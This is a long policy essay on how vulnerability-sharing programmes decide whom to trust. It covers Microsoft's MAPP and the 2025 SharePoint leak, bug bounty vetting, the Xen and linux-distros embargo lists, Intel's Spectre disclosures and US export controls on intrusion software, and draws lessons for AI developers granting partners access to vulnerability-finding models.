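Attackers breached more than 400 organizations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dated the first attempts to exploit the flaws to around 7 July. It attributed attacks to two groups working for the Chinese state and, with moderate confidence, to a third group based in China that was spreading ransomware.

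The three notices went out fourteen days, five days and one day before the fix. The last two match the lead times MAPP gave its experienced and new members, and the first would fit the invited group. If each tier did get its own notice, new members would have learned of the flaw only on the day of the first known attack. A leak from one of them would have had to lead to an attack on a government within hours. That is possible with working code, but a leak from a higher tier seems more likely.

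### A leak, a second discovery or a bad fix?

Some of the damage can be explained without a leak. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025), Microsoft said the attackers in the July campaign were exploiting flaws that its 8 July update had only partly addressed. Attackers could study that update and look for a way around it. Some technical details were also public by the time of the large wave of attacks in mid-July. A better fix might have protected many of the 400 victims even if a member had leaked everything.

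But the attempts on 7 July came before the fix, so a faulty fix can't explain them. The attackers must have either learned of the flaw from someone who knew about it or found it themselves.

Childs, whose own company was a MAPP member and who knew the programme well, called a leak from a member the "likeliest scenario", according to Cyber Security News. The case rests mainly on timing. If a group that found the flaw on its own was equally likely to use it first on any of the roughly 53 days between the contest in mid-May and the fix on 8 July, it had about a one in four chance of doing so in the 14 days between the first notice and the fix. A leak from MAPP would almost guarantee a date within those 14 days, so the timing should multiply the odds of a leak by about four. That would raise a prior estimate of 20% to about 50%.

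Even that may be too generous. Attackers who hold a zero-day have a reason to use it before it is patched, and everyone knows when Patch Tuesday is, so an attack the day before a fix is less surprising. Skilled attackers also knew from Khoa's win that SharePoint could be broken, which could help them decide where to look.

A leak also need not have come from a Chinese company or any other MAPP member. Microsoft's engineers and the contest's organizers also knew about the flaw. A hacker inside any of their networks could have copied the details even if everyone there was honest.

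Better evidence could settle whether there was a leak. A leak would be close to certain if the exploit used on 7 July contained a distinctive piece of Microsoft's proof-of-concept code, as the leaked code of 2012 contained Auriemma's packet. A watermark might then identify the member who leaked it. Evidence that someone had used the attack before 24 June would be strong evidence against a leak, since MAPP members did not yet know about the flaw. Members' logs could show who opened the notices and where the files went next. Outsiders don't have this evidence, though Microsoft may have much of it.

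In July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was looking into a leak from MAPP. In August a Microsoft spokesman, David Cuddy, would not discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft acted without one. Since July 2025 it has restricted members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, as China has done since 2021. Cuddy said these members would no longer get proof-of-concept code, but would get a more general written description at the same time as the fix.

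Chinese firms stayed in the programme, so the change was narrower than some headlines implied. The title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supported the move, overstates it. Microsoft's published member list still includes Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy.

By April 2026 Microsoft had written the restriction into MAPP's tiers:

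| Tier | Earlier rules | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 24 hours before the fix, for all new members | 6 hours before, without proof-of-concept code, for members under reporting laws |
| Entry+ | Did not exist | 24 hours before, for members with no duty to report |
| Advance notification | 5 days before | 5 days before, only for members with no duty to report |
| Validate | By invitation | By invitation, only for members with no duty to report |

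So the restricted members get six hours' notice, slightly better than the treatment Cuddy described. Microsoft has not explained the difference. The page is also inconsistent about new members from other countries. According to its table, every new member starts with six hours' notice, but according to its text, most of those from other countries start with 24.

Applicants must now disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties, which Microsoft's earlier published rules did not require. Asking about this duty is better than asking about nationality, because the duty is what worries Microsoft. It could also reveal such a duty at a company based in Singapore whose analysts work in Shanghai, if the company answers honestly.

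Dakota Cary, who studies China for the security company SentinelOne, called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. But the rule treats every member in an affected country alike, whatever its conduct. Before the change, the researcher Mei Danowski had told The Wire China (*Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025) that two of the older Chinese firms, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, were reasonable choices if they were not on a sanctions list, since both had large global businesses. Customers of such firms, including some outside China, may now get protection later.

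Withholding code also delays attackers less than it used to. Microsoft now says that an attacker can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours. A precise description shared six hours early might be enough for a team with a strong AI model, though a vague one may still be too little to work from. Many systems also remain vulnerable after the fix comes out. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, reports that 38% of critical exposures from Patch Tuesday were still unpatched after more than five days.

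### How well the safeguards worked

The non-disclosure agreement gave Microsoft clear grounds to remove DPTech, although it did not prevent the leak or help catch the company. Removing DPTech protected information about later flaws, but the Remote Desktop code was already public. Neither measure does much about a member that leaks secretly, because Microsoft has to discover the leak before it can act.

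Reducing the detail lowers the value of whatever a member passes on, whether the member is dishonest, hacked or acting under a government's orders. Microsoft could also do this without proving anyone guilty, which was probably the main attraction after two inconclusive inquiries.

It is too early to tell whether the restriction has prevented any leaks. MAPP had three known or suspected leaks in about 17 years. At that rate, there would be about a 78% chance of no leaks in the 17 months after the restriction, even if it had no effect.

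The same record gives a rough check on the earlier assumption that each partner has a 1% annual risk of a serious leak, which made at least one leak 87% likely each year with 200 partners. If MAPP averaged 80 members, it had about 1,360 member-years by 2025. One confirmed leak in that time works out to 0.07% per member per year, and three would be 0.22%. At those rates, 200 partners would have a 14% to 36% chance of at least one leak in a year. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to admit more partners, but the true rate could be much higher, because the count includes only leaks that somebody noticed or suspected.

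### A list of flaws and a tool that finds them

An AI developer can't apply these figures directly to its own program, because a MAPP member and a Glasswing partner have access to different things. Microsoft chooses what goes into each notice, knows every flaw on the list, and has a fix almost ready for each. A member can therefore leak at most one batch of flaws in one company's products, and those flaws become less useful to attackers as customers install the fixes.

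A dishonest partner could do far more harm with direct access to Mythos 5.2 than with a month of Microsoft's notices, because the partner chooses which software to search. If it secretly searches the volunteers' X-ray software and finds the unchecked number, nobody is preparing a fix, and the flaw stays useful until someone else finds it or notices an attack. The partner can then search another program.

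On the other hand, an AI developer has a better chance than Microsoft did of noticing misuse. Through MAPP, Microsoft sent the same information to dozens of firms and had to ask them for logs when something went wrong. A developer that hosts its model already has the equivalent of those logs, and could notice if a hospital supplier suddenly started asking about Exchange servers. But once someone copies an answer into an email, the developer can't track it any better than Microsoft could.

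Giving partners less detail is harder for an AI developer to imitate. Microsoft can remove the code from a notice and leave a description that still helps a defender. An AI developer can make its model refuse to write exploits, but the model may still point out the flaw, which is much of what an attacker needs. The closest equivalent is to run the model on the partner's behalf and hand over only a suggested patch, as Claude Security does for business customers.

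MAPP's simplest rule, which excludes firms that make attack tools, is the least suited to vetting for AI models. Microsoft can exclude these firms because writing a signature doesn't require an attack tool. But the higher access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI are for people who attack systems with permission, so a firm that MAPP would reject for selling penetration-testing tools could be a natural applicant for Red Team Access.

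## How do bug bounties and embargo lists decide whom to trust?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws in an organization's systems. An embargo list is a group of organizations that learn about a flaw before the public does. Both routinely involve strangers abroad. The people who run embargo lists ask more about what an applicant will do with the information, because list members are told about flaws, while bounty participants report flaws they already know about.

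### What a bounty platform checks

Suppose a student in Lagos finds a flaw in the website of a bank that takes reports through HackerOne, an American company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for others. If the bank has only an open disclosure programme, which accepts reports but usually pays nothing, she can submit hers without showing identification. If it offers a bounty, she must now prove her identity first. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, she must photograph a physical identity document for an outside company, Veriff, and repeat the check every year. To collect any money, she also needs a tax form in the same name, according to HackerOne's *Tax Forms*.

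The identity check apparently used to come later. Another HackerOne help page still describes it as available to anyone who has already submitted a valid report.

None of this tests whether the student is honest. Jobert Abma of HackerOne told Canadian parliamentarians that this matters less than it might seem, because most of the systems in question are on the public internet, where anyone can already attack them (openparliament.ca). If a programme turned the student away, it would lose her report, and she would still know about the flaw.

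An identity check can exclude researchers from some countries even when nobody has judged those countries. If Veriff does not support a researcher's document, for example because of the format of a national identity card, HackerOne will not review the document or make an exception.

HackerOne's vetted tier, Clear, has the same problem more severely. Its members have passed a criminal background check and earned at least $15,000 in bounties. But HackerOne lists 14 countries and territories where it says such checks are illegal, and their residents cannot join. The list includes Israel, Hong Kong and Jersey as well as Iran and Syria. Anthropic asks organizations to attest to background checks for its two higher tiers, so an Israeli testing firm could face a similar obstacle unless Anthropic accepts whatever check Israeli law allows.

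### Hack the Pentagon and what followed

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. Participants had to be "U.S. persons" and could not be on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organizations, according to CHIPS's *"Hack the Pentagon" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016). They also needed a US taxpayer number and could not live in a country under US trade sanctions, according to Digital Trends' *Department of Defense officially launches 'Hack the Pentagon' program*. Foreign citizens with permission to work in the United States could take part.

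Digital Trends reported that hackers had to pass a background check before they started. However, the official notice in CHIPS required a criminal check only for people whose reports qualified for a reward, and they could decline it by giving up the money. The department would therefore accept a report from an unscreened American but not from a foreigner living abroad, even though it could have screened them.

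The Department of Defense's pilot drew 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, the first of which arrived 13 minutes after the start. Only 138 reports described valid flaws that nobody had already reported. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The department estimated that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million, according to USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.

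HackerOne arranged the background checks, partly because some hackers feared the department wanted their details for a database of hackers. Foreign applicants to an AI developer may have a similar worry. Anthropic reviews requests for its top tier with the US government, so a foreign electric utility might hesitate to describe its weakest systems in an application that American officials will read.

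Later programmes let in more foreigners:

| Programme | Who could take part | What they could test |
|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | US persons | Some public websites |
| Open disclosure programme, since November 2016 | Anyone in the world | Public websites, and since 2021 all publicly accessible systems |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | Vetted people from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Some public websites |
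| Hack the Air Force 3.0, 2018 | People from 191 countries | Applications recently moved to the cloud |
| Bounties run by Synack, a security firm | Highly vetted researchers | Sensitive internal systems |

Gulick's *Do you have what it takes to 'Hack the Air Force'?* reports that the bug bounty's 2017 expansion extended eligibility only to America's closest intelligence partners. The following year, according to the U.S. Air Force, the program was open to people from 191 countries, though FedScoop reported that nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were still excluded. USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon* describes the Pentagon's contract with Synack, which covers systems that an ordinary internet user cannot reach.

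The open programme has no nationality rule and pays nothing. Its early researchers of the year lived in Ukraine, Kosovo and Rome, according to The Record's *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*. By April 2023 it had processed 45,000 reports, and 25,762 of the reported flaws had needed some kind of repair. The department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) has since announced the 50,000th report. The programme therefore received many useful reports without checking nationality. Because it gave researchers only legal permission and some recognition, a dishonest participant gained very little by joining.

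The Pentagon vetted people strictly when it gave them something they could not otherwise have, whether money or access to internal systems. An AI developer that followed the same practice would accept flaw reports from anyone and reserve its strictest checks for access to its most capable models.

### The wrong people in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, HackerOne stopped paying researchers in Russia and Belarus, citing US sanctions and export controls. It also emailed Ukrainians to say that payments to hackers "based in Ukraine, Russia or Belarus" had been paused, according to The Stack. The sanctions covered only the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupied.

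HackerOne's chief executive, Marten Mickos, made things worse by tweeting that the company would redirect the earnings of people in sanctioned countries to charity. A researcher known as xnwup told TechCrunch (2022) that HackerOne was taking $25,000 "because I am a Belarusian citizen". xnwup supported Ukraine and was afraid after speaking out against the Belarusian government.

HackerOne then withdrew the charity plan, calling it an error, and said it would hold the money in separate accounts until the law allowed payment. It said it had never blocked lawful payments to Ukraine, though extra screening had delayed some. It also admitted that a message to fifteen Ukrainians in the Clear tier about further background checks was "poorly worded". PortSwigger's *Platform apologizes for 'poor communication' over bug bounty payouts* quotes the company's apology.

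Some of this harm was unavoidable for a company that has to obey American sanctions. HackerOne made this point, noting that war affects people whether or not they support their government, and its rivals Intigriti and Bugcrowd froze payments too. But the sanctions did not require HackerOne to send its message to all of Ukraine. It was also unclear whether the rule depended on where people lived, as Mickos's tweets suggested, or on their citizenship, as xnwup understood it. An AI developer that has not settled this question before a crisis will have to settle it quickly while partners are locked out.

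HackerOne was right, though, to keep accepting vulnerability reports from sanctioned regions while it withheld payment. Similarly, a developer that has to suspend a foreign partner's use of a model could still tell the partner about flaws in the partner's own software, if the law allows it. Export law treats disclosing flaws more leniently than other transfers of hacking technology.

A bug bounty platform's own employees can abuse their access. In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed a malicious insider incident. In *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised*, Cimpanu (2022) recalled that three years earlier a Romanian researcher had accused HackerOne employees of copying his reports and submitting similar ones to other companies. Security firms that run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for foreign customers face much the same risk, since their staff see every customer's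 unfixed flaws.

### Xen's public test

Xen is free software that lets one physical computer run many separate virtual ones. Cloud companies use it to rent parts of the same machine to different customers, so a flaw in Xen might let one customer access another's data. Xen's maintainers warn a list of organizations before they publish a fix.

Xen Project's *Security policy* admits four kinds of organization to its embargo list: public hosting companies, vendors of systems based on Xen, distributors of operating systems that support it, and very large users (roughly 300,000 virtual machines or more). It has no rule about nationality. An applicant writes to a public mailing list with links to web pages that prove it offers a real service, uses Xen and has a way for outsiders to report flaws in confidence. The security team posts its decision on the same list. The team cannot accept an incomplete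 application, and a rejected applicant can appeal.

As a rule of thumb, the policy says a free project with two or three active volunteers who each work three or four hours a week is very likely to get in, while a project with one developer working a few hours a month probably won't. The two volunteers who maintain the X-ray software could use this to tell roughly how likely they were to get in. They couldn't do that for the most capable models from either Anthropic's or OpenAI's published rules.

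Members normally get the details two working weeks before publication. Until publication, they may tell customers only that a problem exists, its reference number and the planned date. They need the security team's permission to install the fix on their own machines, because a visible change could reveal the flaw. Since January 2026, the security team, not the person who found the flaw, has controlled late changes to the date, so that members cannot pressure the finder to move it.

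Xen adopted these strict rules after an embargo in 2014 exposed problems with its old ones. In September of that year the list received an embargoed warning about a serious flaw, XSA-108, and some hosting companies told their customers to expect reboots. In the six days from 26 September to 1 October, when the embargo ended, 27 organizations joined the list, including Alibaba, presumably because they had guessed that something was wrong. The security team wrote afterwards, in Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities*, that the list's membership criteria had been ambiguous and difficult to work with. The following year Xen Project made applications public and rewrote the criteria so that observers could check them too.

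Those 27 decisions show what happens when the vetting waits until a flaw has been found.

Xen also removes members from its list. It dropped Intel in 2015 after a review, apparently because the policy already let the team tell hardware makers about particular flaws when necessary, so Intel could receive the warnings that concerned it without permanent membership.

Requiring public evidence, though, can make it hard for organizations with confidential users to qualify. In a 2021 message to xen-devel, the Xen project's developer mailing list, Charles-H. Schulz asked Xen to find a way to include the French government's computer emergency team on its embargo list. The team was in touch with many Xen users in the public sector and critical infrastructure, but it struggled to show that it met the criteria because it could not reveal who they were. No national emergency team is on the published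 list today. An AI developer could avoid this problem by accepting confidential evidence from public bodies, but outsiders couldn't check the resulting decision.

Xen's greater weakness is that, unlike MAPP, it doesn't ask whether a member must report vulnerabilities to its government. Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360 are on its list. Members promise to keep embargoed flaws secret, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if the law in a member's country forbids that secrecy.

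### What linux-distros asks of its members

Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, and a flaw in a shared component affects most of them at once. Openwall, a security project, hosts the linux-distros list, on which their security teams receive advance warning. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets nine criteria for membership. Country isn't among them, and ALT Linux, which is developed in Russia, is a member. The most demanding criteria concern what the applicant does:

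- It has users outside its own organization.
- It can point to at least a year of publicly fixing security flaws, with each fix released within 10 days of the flaw becoming public.
- It doesn't merely repackage another distribution, unless it can show that membership would speed up its own fixes.
- It will help run the list.
- Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on a related public list, vouches for one of its people.

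The 10-day rule is well designed. Openwall reasons that an organization that takes a long time to fix a flaw would do little with a week's head start. The same is true of hospital software. If the viewer company usually takes five months to release a fix, finding its flaws sooner won't protect hospitals much until the company releases fixes faster, even if its owner in Abu Dhabi is trustworthy.

Members may share a warning only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. A member that leaks must tell the list immediately, investigate, and report how far the information spread. Such a duty would have given Microsoft a stronger claim to MAPP members' logs after the Exchange attacks, but it does not help with a member that leaks on purpose.

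Members of the list also have assigned tasks. Amazon, for example, monitors public websites for signs of leaks, and Ubuntu tests proposed fixes. Because this work is visible, it makes the members who do it easier to distinguish from those who only read.

Openwall's last safeguard is a time limit on embargoes of 14 days, though it prefers fewer than seven. Openwall (2026) recorded 139 embargoed reports between January and October, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. A few ran far over the limit, and the longest lasted 58 days, for a report that turned out to be "AI slop". In May, a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag became public about four hours after a request to keep it secret for five days.

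The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that "all early-disclosure lists are leaks," because governments would not otherwise allow them to exist. He gave no example, and the known leaks from MAPP are too few to prove that every list leaks. He also asked who should be on the list when the whole world runs the software, which is harder to answer. AI makes that question harder still. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that most AI-found bugs sent to the kernel's private security list were duplicates. Those duplicates support Anthropic's reason for shortening its embargoes.

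### Intel tells its customers first

Spectre and Meltdown are design flaws in computer processors that let a program read data it should not have access to. Google's researchers reported them to Intel in June 2017, and the news broke on 3 January 2018, six days before the planned announcement. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before telling the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news.

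Critics feared that the Chinese government could have learned about the flaws from those companies and exploited them before American agencies knew about them. The Journal reported no evidence that this had happened. Intel said that it had meant to brief officials before the announcement but that the early publicity prevented it.

It made sense to tell large cloud companies first, because the flaws might have let one customer on a shared machine read another's data, and only the cloud company could install the fix on the underlying system. Alibaba could protect all its customers this way, while the Department of Homeland Security could mostly only advise people to install fixes that others had to write. Telling any government early also carries risks. Intelligence agencies collect flaws as well as report them, and a foreign customer might object to the US government hearing first as strongly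 as Americans objected to the Chinese government hearing first.

Even so, Intel could have told the US government sooner without excluding Alibaba. Including a foreign company because it can fix the problem doesn't justify leaving the developer's own government uninformed for six months. Telling a company like Alibaba would also be riskier today, because the developer would first need to know whether China's reporting law applied to that company.

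### What a good record proves

Bounty platforms and embargo lists both rely on track records. But the case of Positive Technologies suggested that a record of reporting flaws is better evidence of skill than of honesty.

Suppose two firms each find 100 flaws a year. One reports them all, while the other reports 90 and sells 10 to an intelligence service. An outsider sees only that one firm reported 100 flaws and the other 90, and would have no reason to prefer the first.

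A long record does give a researcher something to lose. Someone who has earned $15,000 in bounties, as Clear requires, might lose future bounty income if HackerOne caught them selling a flaw. That risk deters only people who expect to get caught and who earn more from bounties than they could from the sale.

Better evidence comes from how an organization has handled other people's secrets. A Linux distribution that has spent five years on the linux-distros mailing list has received reports of hundreds of unfixed flaws, and other members have had the motive and skill to notice a leak. They could still have missed a quiet leak to one government. But such a record covers the conduct a developer cares about, and foreign organizations can earn it without American accreditation. So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such a record among its published criteria.

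Bug bounties also differ from early model access in what participants gain by joining. The student in Lagos found her flaw without the bank's help, and HackerOne gave her no new means of finding another. A partner admitted to Red Team Access gains a new ability, which it can use on software whose owners have never heard of the partner. The Synack bounties are the nearest equivalent among the Pentagon's programmes, but their researchers could test only systems the department had chosen.

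## What do export controls on intrusion software teach about sorting countries and users?

A partner with Red Team Access can use an American model to write working attacks on software it does not own. In 2013, governments agreed to restrict exports of tools made for writing such attacks. The first American draft rule would have required a licence for nearly every foreign recipient, and the government withdrew it after security researchers objected. The current American restrictions depend on the combination of the recipient's country, the type of organization and the intended use. An AI developer might vet partners in a similar way.

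### What the 2013 entries cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among states on exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its purpose is to prevent destabilizing build-ups of arms, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*). The members revise their control lists by consensus every December. Each must then write the changes into its own law, according to *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Russia, Japan and Italy are members, but Israel and China are not, according to *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

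The 2013 entries concern "intrusion software". Roughly, this means software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its defences, and then takes or changes data or makes a program run an outsider's instructions. An image file that got past the protections of a hospital's image viewer and took control of it would probably qualify, but a file that only crashed the viewer would not.

Oddly, the entries leave out intrusion software itself. They cover what surrounds it:

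- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software,
- software specially designed to develop or produce those systems, and
- technology, meaning technical knowledge, required to develop intrusion software.

A separate entry covers equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale.

The Wassenaar members had government spyware in mind, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). A police force that buys spyware gets a control panel from which officers infect phones and read their contents, and the first item on the list describes that panel well. Leaving out the intrusion software was sensible, because otherwise an activist who crossed a border with an infected phone would be exporting it. But the third item partly undid the benefit, because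 explaining how to write an exploit needed a licence even though exporting the exploit itself did not.

### Why researchers fought the American draft

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, that would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The controlled tools included penetration-testing products, and the controlled technology included private research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials could have demanded an applicant's source code, and by default they would have refused a licence for any product with zero-day exploit capabilities.

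Under the draft, officials would look favourably on applications to export to most American subsidiaries, to commercial partners in a group of close allies, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. This improved an exporter's chances of getting a licence, but the exporter still had to apply and wait.

Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Its engineers worked in many countries, and Martin and Willis (2015), writing for the company, thought the rules could cover the engineers' emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. The bureau had said the controls would not cover information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Google's lawyers read the text and disagreed. They wanted a standing exemption for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer to get it fixed.

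Some of the trouble came from how the United States drafted its version of the controls. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had adopted the same control-list entries without trying to control exploits themselves. The British version also did not cover vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs to see whether it breaks.

Japan's version, though, was already hindering defensive work. Hewlett-Packard (HP) then owned the Zero Day Initiative, which passes the winning attacks at its Pwn2Own contests to the makers of the products they break. HP pulled out of the November 2015 contest in Japan. Jewel Timpe, HP's threat research manager, told Threatpost that researchers' findings had to reach HP and then the manufacturer in real time, and that HP saw no quick and easy way to do this within the rules. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking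 contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP's statement, which blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". The conference's organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent about $1 million on legal advice, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

HP had no such difficulty with Canada, whose rules Ruiu and Timpe both found much clearer, and it planned to return to Vancouver the next spring. But Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) quotes an email from earlier that year in which the initiative warned contestants in Vancouver that exploits were "export controlled items" and that they should consult lawyers.

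The initiative was back in Tokyo by autumn 2017, as Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) announced. That was shortly before Wassenaar's members published the exemptions described below, so Japan's rule can't have made the contest impossible. The initiative's new owner, Trend Micro, was a Japanese company, which may have helped. HP probably left mainly because it couldn't tell what the law required. An AI developer with vague eligibility rules should likewise expect cautious foreign firms not to apply.

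### The exemptions of 2017

The bureau received almost 300 comments on its draft. It had retracted the rule by January 2016, when the House Oversight Committee heard evidence from Microsoft, Symantec and others. At the end of February, the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the entries themselves. In Congress, Langevin (2016) welcomed the decision in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*.

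In December 2017, Wassenaar's members published three changes they had agreed on (Federal Register, 2022). They narrowed the entry on tools by replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which better fits a spyware operator's panel. They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. And they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

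The third change matters most for choosing partners. Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means giving the people who deal with an attack the information they need. The X-ray researcher could explain her finding to volunteers anywhere in the world, including how an attacker would use it. The exemption would not cover two researchers who swapped exploit techniques across a border just to improve their skills.

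Companies later complained that these definitions were too narrow, since defenders also share information to prevent future attacks. The bureau kept the definitions, replying that much of what the companies described, such as the tactics of known attackers, had never needed a licence.

The exemption also covers only technology. A tool that builds exploits stays on the list even if its user wants it for disclosure.

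### License Exception ACE, step by step

The United States adopted the entries in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar's members first agreed on them. The rule also created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), a standing permission to export without applying for a license. The bureau revised ACE in May 2022, mainly to clarify which recipients count as governments.

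ACE relies on the bureau's country groups, lists of countries labeled with a letter and a number. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:2 nuclear weapons, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missiles and D:5 American arms embargoes. The conditions in the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, amount to five steps.

1. The exporter checks the destination. ACE never covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.
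2. If the recipient is a government body, the exporter checks whether its country is in any D group. If so, ACE is unavailable, with two exceptions for countries that are also in group A:6, which at present means Israel and Taiwan. Police and courts there may receive digital traces of an attack on a bank, hospital or other favoured organization. National incident response teams may receive the tools themselves, but only to respond to incidents, handle vulnerability disclosure or help investigate an attack.
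3. If the recipient is not a government body, only D:1 and D:5 matter. A private company in any other country passes this step, unless step 1 already excluded it.
4. A private recipient in D:1 or D:5 needs a further reason. It can belong to a favoured class: subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions. Or the export can be for disclosure or incident response. The third possibility is a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States.
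5. Whoever the recipient is, ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

An exporter that fails one of these steps can still look for another exception or apply for a licence.

In step 2, "government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as electricity, water and telephone companies if a government holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. But an organization in a favoured class never counts as a government body, even if the state owns all of it.

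One company asked the bureau to drop the part about acting on a government's behalf, arguing that exporters would otherwise have to investigate the affiliations of every foreign researcher and bug bounty hunter before talking to them. The bureau refused, and accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this. Without that part, a government that could not receive a tool directly could get it by hiring a contractor.

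"Reason to know" has the same meaning as "knowledge" in the rest of US export law. It includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. Companies asked for guidance on how this applies to hacking tools, but the bureau referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customer.

The bureau also closed a loophole in 2022. Encryption products have their own licence exception, so an exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool and sent it under that exception without going through step 5. The bureau added the same restriction on unauthorized use to the encryption exception.

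The law firm DLA Piper thought all this would leave ACE with few uses, and its *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific". That is fair, since an exporter needs to know who owns the recipient and whom it works for. But most of the hard questions arise only for recipients in the D groups, so for a private firm in France the exporter can go almost directly to step 5.

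### Four applicants

Suppose an American company sells a tool that builds exploits and delivers them to machines the buyer wants to test, and four foreign organizations want to buy it. The country groups in the table come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which includes changes made in July 2026.

| Applicant | Country's relevant groups | Type of recipient under ACE | Can it have the tool without a licence? |
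|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese bank | None | Non-government | Yes |
| Israel's national response team | D:2, D:3, D:4, A:6 | Government | Only for incidents, disclosure and investigations |
| Vietnamese hospital | D:1, D:3 | Favoured class | Yes |
| Chinese security firm | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Non-government | Only for disclosure and incident response |

All four answers assume that the seller has no reason to expect unauthorized use.

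The Japanese bank passes whatever its business, because Japan is in none of the D groups. A Japanese ministry or a two-person security firm in Osaka would pass too.

The Israeli team can get the tool without a licence during an attack on the country's networks, but the seller would need a licence to supply it for routine tests of government websites. A response team that served one ministry would need a licence in either case, because the exception covers only national teams. A private Israeli security company faces fewer limits than either team. Israel is not in D:1 or D:5, so the company could use the tool for any authorized testing as long as it was not working for the government.

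Israel's government is restricted because of lists about nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. Those lists are weak evidence of how its response team would handle an exploit, so the restriction is hard to defend as a judgement about hacking.

ACE favours organizations that seem unlikely to attack anyone. The Vietnamese hospital qualifies because it treats patients, even if the state runs it, but few hospitals employ people who could use such a tool. The software contractor in Hanoi that keeps the hospital's systems running is in no favoured class, so it could receive the tool only for disclosure or incident response. The contractor would be a better fit than the hospital for the linux-distros list, whose members are chosen for their ability to fix vulnerabilities quickly.

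For the Chinese firm, the answer depends on why it wants the tool. If the American company has found a flaw in the firm's product, it can send what the firm needs to fix the flaw, but it can't send the tool for general research. If the firm is acting for a Chinese ministry, the American company needs a licence to send the tool even for disclosure, although it can send a technical explanation of the flaw without one.

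ACE has no condition about China's law on reporting vulnerabilities to the government. A firm subject to that law could lawfully receive details of an unfixed flaw and then have to report them to the state. Such a firm might count as "acting on behalf of" the government, but the text is unclear. Microsoft's newer MAPP rules address the problem more directly by asking applicants whether they have a duty to report.

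ACE is also less strict with foreign employees than the emergency controls of June 2026. Under ACE, a Chinese engineer at a private company in Texas could normally work with the exploit-building tool, because the rule is more lenient on deemed exports than on shipments to China. The exceptions would be nationals of the four embargoed countries, people working for certain governments, and those likely to misuse the tool.

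### Country lists change, and they differ by purpose

The table could be out of date within a year. In July 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. The stated aim was "enhanced favorable treatment". Before the change, an exporter needed a licence to send the tool to a government body in Abu Dhabi. Afterwards, the exporter could use the licence exception ACE, though the body's conduct might not have changed.

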